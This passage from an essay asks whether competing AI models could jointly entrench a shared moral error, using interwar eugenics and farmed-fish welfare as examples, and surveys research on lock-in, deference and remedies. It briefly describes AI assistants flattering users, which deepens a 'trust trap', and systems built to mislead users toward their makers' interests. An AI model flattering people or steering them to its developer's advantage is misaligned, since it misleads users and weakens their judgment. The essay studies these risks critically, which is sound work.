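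Measuring agreement with people is also a poor way to detect the kind of mistake eugenicists made. A model that agreed with most educated people in 1925 would have scored well, even though it would probably have attributed much poverty and crime to bad heredity.

### Models trained only on old text

Some researchers have trained models only on text written before a certain date. If these models repeat the errors of their period, that would show how easily models can pick up a mistaken consensus from their training text.

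The largest of them is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained it on books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and legal cases from before 1931. When asked about 2026, it described a world of steamships and railways, and it called a second world war unlikely. The training text for Luo and colleagues' TypewriterLM stops at 1913, and versions of Ranke-4B have cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

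Models of this kind can reproduce prejudice. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the opening words "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model produced a stereotype of the time, a Jewish innkeeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a statistical article and invented population figures that contradicted each other within three lines. Because the prompt named the subject, this shows that the prejudice can be elicited, but not how often it would appear unprompted. A neutral opening about news from Warsaw led to a birth announcement.

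Nobody seems to have published such models' answers to questions about eugenics or heredity. The closest work is probably *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), in which people try to predict Talkie's answers to 12 moral questions that made sense both in 1930 and today. The researchers sampled many answers to each question and kept those that were coherent, concise and possible to guess. This selection suits a guessing task, but the chosen answers may not represent the model's usual ones.

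Talkie also represents its period imperfectly. Luo and colleagues report that it could name the American president of 1936, so some later text must have got into its training data. The model's download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, says that its developers used another language model to judge its answers during post-training, which may have made those answers more modern. *Chronologic* (2026) found that recent GPT models could imitate the style of a particular decade better than Talkie.

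Luo and colleagues tried to avoid such leaks in TypewriterLM. They removed modern library stamps and catalogue notes from scanned books, and in post-training they allowed only answers built from the words of a source written before 1913. Their tests suggest that this mostly worked, since the model assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1913 than to descriptions of earlier events. But nearly 98% of its training text comes from books in Harvard's library, and most of that dates from the nineteenth century, before eugenics became a large movement.

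Talkie's text is better suited to a test because it covers the 1920s. It may well include the Supreme Court's ruling on Carrie Buck, the textbooks that recommended sterilisation, and the published objections of Walter Lippmann and Thomas Hunt Morgan. If separate teams trained models on text from that decade and all the models produced the claim that feeble-mindedness was a single inherited condition, the result would show that shared text can be enough to reproduce the error, even when that text includes objections to it.

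## Would competition among AI developers expose an error they all share?

Suppose that every leading model treats the suffering of farmed fish as if it counted for nothing, and that this is a moral mistake. A ministry asks several models whether farms should have to stun fish before killing them. All of them advise against it because stunning costs money, and the ministry drops the plan. (Readers who think that fish really don't count can imagine the opposite mistake, in which the models give weight to something that has no interests.)

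One argument for expecting competition to correct a shared error is that a rival company should eventually notice the mistake, fix it and win customers by pointing it out. This argument has three premises: developers make their mistakes independently, rivals gain by exposing one another's mistakes, and correction comes before people defer to the models so much that the mistake becomes permanent.

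### The case for competition

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) give probably the most careful published version of the argument in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They describe a doctor who consults AI systems from several drug companies. Each system favours good treatment but also its own maker's drugs. These biases cancel out when the systems' goals are averaged, so the average matches the doctor's goals even though no single system's goals do.

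Collina and colleagues assume that some weighted mixture of the developers' goals, with no negative weights, comes within a small distance ε of the user's own goals, whatever she does and whatever the facts turn out to be. In one version of their model, the user tries every system and picks the one that serves her best. They prove that in any equilibrium, where no developer can do better by changing its system, the user gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned system would give her, on a scale from 0 to 1.

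The proof is short if ε is zero. Suppose the user were doing worse than she would with a perfectly aligned system. Any developer could win her over by offering that system. If none has a reason to, the switch must leave every developer no better off. But her goals are a mixture of theirs, so the switch would leave her no better off either, which contradicts the assumption.

This argument is mainly about motives. In the model, everyone reasons correctly from the same accurate probabilities, so developers may want to mislead the user but never share a false belief. We can still apply the argument to the fish example if we treat the AI models' indifference to fish as a goal.

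### Do developers err independently?

Collina and colleagues offer one reason to expect their condition to hold. If each developer aims at the user's goals and misses at random, the misses cancel out as the number of developers grows. For A possible actions and Y possible states of the world, the average of k independent systems comes within ε of the user's goals with probability at least 1 − δ if

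k > (ln(2AY) − ln δ) / (2ε²)

With two actions, two states, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires 254 systems. It is conservative, so fewer would often be enough, but there are only a handful of leading developers.

More seriously, the formula assumes developers are right on average. Suppose stunning makes people worse off by 1 unit and spares fish suffering worth 3 units, for a net benefit of 2 units. If every model gives fish no weight, every model scores the plan at −1, and the average is also −1. If the models give fish between 0% and 20% of the weight they deserve, the highest score is 3 × 0.2 − 1, or −0.4, and the ministry still drops the plan.

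Collina and colleagues' experiments can't rule out an error that all AI developers share. In one, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 100 versions of an instruction to judge ethical scenarios. The best mixture of the resulting answers had about half the squared error of the best single version. But they measured error against the same model's answers to the original instruction, so any mistake built into GPT-4.1-mini would have counted as correct. Their tests with people's film ratings and survey answers are more informative, and mixtures generally matched those more closely than the best single model did. But survey answers only show what people think, and most people may share the models' view of fish.

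In the earlier comparisons, models from different companies often chose the same wrong answer, which also counts against their independence. Some evidence on moral questions supports independence. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who found in 2025 that models agreed little about everyday dilemmas. But two models can disagree about which of two flatmates behaved badly while both assuming that only people's interests matter, and a dilemma between flatmates would not reveal that assumption.

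### Do rivals gain by exposing a shared error?

Competition works well when customers can tell that an answer was wrong. A company that follows bad tax advice may have to pay a fine, and a rival adviser can win its business by giving better advice. The ministry pays no fine when fish suffer, so it is less likely to find out that the advice it followed about them was wrong.

Collina and colleagues measure success by the user's own goals. By that measure, a model that ignores fish is best for a customer who thinks fish don't matter. Their theorem therefore implies that competition will give her a model that shares her mistake.

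*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, considers many users with different goals. If developers can tailor their models to each user, then under a fairly weak condition every user does about as well as with a perfectly aligned common model. If each developer must give all users the same model, competition can settle into a state where the models are uninformative. Tailoring therefore serves people better by their own standards. But a developer could then sell a model that gives weight to fish welfare to people who already care about fish. That would keep the minority view in use without challenging anyone else.

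A rival also has to notice the mistake before it can expose it. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, the computer engineer Wei Dai discusses "illegible problems", crucially important problems that almost nobody is aware of. A developer that solved one would find it hard to advertise the improvement. It might also have to admit that its earlier models had been wrong.

Competition can reward some moral constraints. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) considers people and firms that let AI systems handle their dealings with one another. If the other side can see which system a firm uses, the firm has a reason to choose one that cannot cheat, because that makes the firm easier to trust. This holds even though one might expect such a system to lose out to one that can cheat. The incentive protects trading partners, but it does much less for those who cannot choose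 whom they deal with, such as fish or the inmates of a 1920s institution.

The ministry might try to make up for weak incentives by consulting several models itself. Collina and colleagues show that this can fail even when the advisers have opposite biases. In their example, a judge knows that two thirds of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor always wants a conviction, a defence lawyer always wants an acquittal, and each plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The lawyer vouches for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. Anyone the lawyer vouches for has a one-half chance of being guilty, and the judge acquits them. She gets a third of her cases wrong, which is no better than convicting everyone. To do better, she needs advisers who respond to each other.

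### Would correction come in time?

People learn from models, and developers train models on what people write and prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows how this loop could make a whole population confident of a falsehood. People keep using new evidence of their own, unlike in an information cascade, but it affects their beliefs less and less.

In their mathematical model, many people estimate an unknown quantity. They keep making new measurements, which contain random errors, and report their current beliefs to a single AI model, which combines the reports and broadcasts the result. Each person treats the broadcast as new evidence, although it partly repeats what that person reported earlier. The AI model also treats people's updated beliefs as new evidence, so both the people and the AI model count the same measurements repeatedly.

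Trust here is the weight one side gives to the other's stated confidence, where 1 means as much as it gives its own. Whether false beliefs lock in depends on the number of people multiplied by the AI model's trust in each person and by each person's trust in the AI model. If the result is above 1, the population becomes more and more certain of a wrong value. If it is 1 or less, beliefs converge on the truth. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 on each side is enough for lock-in.

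This product is the factor by which an old belief grows each time it passes from people to the AI model and back. If it is 1.1, a measurement eventually counts about 117 times (1.1 to the 50th power) as much as one made 50 round trips later, so chance errors in the first few measurements largely decide what everyone believes. If it is 0.9, an old belief shrinks with each round trip, and early and late measurements end up counting about equally.

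Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each person's view less weight as a group grows, so the condition may be harder to meet than having millions of users suggests. If the AI model gave the whole crowd only as much weight as one person, lock-in would happen only if people trusted the model more than themselves.

Their theorem covers any pattern of trust, so it also applies to competing developers. If five AI models all learn from the same people, and those people divide their trust equally among the models, the product is the same as with one model. If each model has its own fifth of the users and learns only from them, the product is a fifth as large. Groups that still lock in may also settle on different errors, and people could notice the disagreement. So in this model, competition helps only if the AI models learn from different people.

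The model also assumes that people never talk to one another and that nobody corrects for the double counting. It leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI system can learn without human help, and Qiu and colleagues say it is an open question how these would interact with the loop. The model is too optimistic about the fish example in one respect, because it gives everyone a steady supply of unbiased measurements when nobody has a way to measure whose interests count.

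The evidence that this is already happening is weak. Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate both 100 people and an authority they repeatedly consulted about four controversial topics. On each topic, the simulated people's views converged near one extreme, but this may reflect the model's tendencies more than human behaviour.

Qiu and colleagues also studied about 838,000 real conversations with OpenAI's models. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version was released. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six estimates suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence and are not sure why the drops occurred.

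### Assistants that hold on to old values

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study a related danger. In their model, everyone has a personal assistant, and the values that work best in society keep changing. The assistant learns its user's values from past behaviour, and its influence pulls the user back towards them. Experience pulls the user towards the values that work best now. If these change at a steady speed, the number of time steps by which the user lags behind is

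(a + b) / (bc)

where a is the strength of the assistant's influence, b is how fast the assistant updates its picture of the user, and c is how fast the user learns from experience. With the researchers' default values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the user is 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's influence, it would be 20. An assistant that updated five times as fast would reduce the lag to 24.

Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "trust trap". Simulated users rely on an assistant as long as its values resemble their own, so they keep using it even when both sets of values are out of date. In one simulation of an extreme change, users weakly influenced by their assistants recovered quickly, while those strongly influenced did not recover and kept using them. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it hides the differences between user and assistant.

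The model assumes that people with outdated values suffer for it and learn as a result. A ministry that ignores fish may not suffer, so c would be close to zero and the lag would become enormous. Tomašev and colleagues do not claim that the values that work best are morally right.

### Why AI developers may be worse placed than interwar institutions

Eugenics spread over decades through lectures, textbooks and committees, but in a day an AI developer can change the advice that all its users receive. People may also examine that advice less carefully. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a search engine returns documents and leaves readers to judge them, while a language model gives a single fluent answer. They think the main danger is that this makes evaluation optional.

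Even sensible people may stop checking. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) uses an economic model to show that good advice can lead to worse decisions if it makes people gather less information. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to an official who starts with no idea which of two options is right. An investigation would give her the right answer 95% of the time but reduce her net benefit by 0.2. She investigates, because 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75, which is better than the 0.5 she would expect from guessing. If an AI model then offers free advice that is right 80% of the time, she will skip the investigation, because 0.8 is better than 0.75. Her net benefit is higher, but her decisions are now right 80% of the time instead of 95%.

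Other people also lose what they might have learned from her investigation. If a model had given Lionel Penrose a confident answer about the causes of mental disability, he might never have carried out his Colchester survey.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that deferring to AI can entrench mistakes more deeply than deferring to human experts. People can notice when a human expert hesitates, contradicts himself or breaks the rules of his field, but an AI system gives fewer such clues. The argument is more convincing for a system that only returns a diagnosis than for a language model, which can express doubt and give reasons. But many models seem reluctant to express doubt. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models tended to give a single answer about which patient should get a kidney, where people would often hesitate. Their choices also differed systematically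 from people's, for example in how they treated patients with dependents.

Models also learn from text that other companies' models wrote. As models write more of the internet, a view they all share will appear more often in the text that developers use to train later models. Geneticists read one another's papers too, but many also studied plants, flies or patients, where they could find evidence against what they had read.

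### Why they may be better placed

Researchers can put the same question to a model thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, which nobody could have done with the world's eugenicists. They could describe an animal's nerves and behaviour, vary only the name of the species, and see whether the advice changes. If the advice is to protect a mouse but not a fish with the same signs of pain, something other than those signs is affecting the answer.

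However, such tests detect inconsistency, and a consistent model can still be wrong. For example, a model that gave no weight to any animal would pass the species test. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for the quality of its moral arguments. Its verdicts became more decisive and more stable, but it accepted users' framing more often and became worse at identifying the morals of fables.

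Researchers can also retrain a model on different text. If a developer suspected that indifference to fish came from writing about cookery and fishing, it could leave that writing out and see what changed. Historians studying how training affected geneticists can only compare a few people from Cambridge and Oxford. But hardly anyone except a leading model's developer could afford to retrain it.

Exams with known answers provide another check. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) comes closer to moral questions by testing how well models judge philosophical arguments. It raises the worry that safety training could make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas. Newer and larger models generally did better, as their other abilities would suggest. This is mildly reassuring, but the ranking could be the same if all the models shared a blind spot.

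These advantages mostly help people who already suspect a mistake, and deference means fewer people will suspect one. AI developers are therefore probably better able than interwar institutions to correct an error once someone points it out, but less likely to have anyone point it out.

### Which remedies would help?

The proposed remedies work at different stages, and researchers have tested only some of them.

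| Remedy | What it would change | Tests with AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring error correlation before counting agreement | How much people trust agreement between models | Many, on questions with known answers |
| Deliberately different training | Whether models share the error | Small models, judged by how well they predict text |
| Learning methods designed for monoculture | How often all models fail on the same case | Mathematical proofs |
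| Outside evaluators | Who looks for the error | None known for shared moral errors |
| Protected human dissent | Whether people still produce criticism | None known |
| Reversible decisions | How much harm the error does before people find it | None known |

Measuring error correlation would keep the ministry from treating five similar models as five independent advisers. The ministry would still need another way to find the right answer, and it would have to assume that models which share factual errors also share moral ones.

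Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, ran a small experiment on the effect of training models on different text. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, then repeatedly trained each group on its own combined output. The single model did best at first because it saw all the text, but it deteriorated quickly. Groups of four did best on average over ten rounds. The advantage of diversity grew with larger models and more text.

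Hodel and West measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text, which is weak evidence of whether the models' moral views were right. Dividing the texts at random would also leave the same attitude to fish in every portion. To vary that attitude, developers would have to suspect which viewpoints mattered and choose texts accordingly, for example by giving one model more writing from traditions that forbid killing animals.

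In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether developers can use one dataset to produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. Retraining can help if failures come from random choices during training. They prove that for sufficiently stable training methods, the chance that every run fails shrinks exponentially with the number of runs.

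Training more models on the same data doesn't help much if the data lack something. Suppose 1% of qualified job applicants come from an unusual background. A random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. If it includes none, every model trained on it may reject such applicants. A sample of 500 reduces this chance to less than 1%, but it helps only because it is likely to include the missing people. If most writing ignores the interests of fish, a larger sample of writing will mostly ignore them too.

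Outside evaluators can look for errors that a developer has no reason to find, but only if they don't share the developer's assumptions. Laurence Brock's committee on sterilisation was formally separate from the Eugenics Society but still adopted much of its view. Evaluators could also check whether people are becoming too dependent on models. *Does AI Help or Harm?* recommends recording how often people still run tests, check records and search for information after receiving advice. Qiu and colleagues want randomised trials of the feedback loop. They think AI companies are best placed to run these trials, but suggest that outsiders could run them with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

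Human dissent needs protection because people may be tempted to let models think for them. Lange proposes that people should usually defer to a reliable AI system, but withhold or reconsider their trust when the question lies outside the area where someone has validated the system, when there is evidence of systematic bias, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when they have reasons the system probably did not consider. In the fish example, the models all agree, so disagreement between them would never prompt people to reconsider. The first condition would still apply, because nobody has validated the models on whose interests count.

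Models might also help people to disagree with them. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) proposes systems that behave like a good philosophy tutor, who teaches students the main views without pushing them towards one. Earlier models were poor at this. In *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024), philosophers complained that models gave vague answers and avoided controversy, and one thought they reinforced the status quo. Newer models may well be better, but students would still not learn the case for fish from a tutor that left it out. Universities and governments could therefore pay some people to work on unpopular questions without relying on models.

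Reversible decisions would help even if every attempt to find the error failed for years. A guest on Wiblin's podcast argues that locking in today's best guesses about a good future could make errors we can't yet see permanent. Sterilisation was especially bad in this respect because repealing the law did not undo the operations. The ministry could let farms operate without stunning for five years and require a new decision after that, instead of promising that the rules will never change. Fish would still suffer in the meantime, and the review would achieve little if officials asked the same models again.
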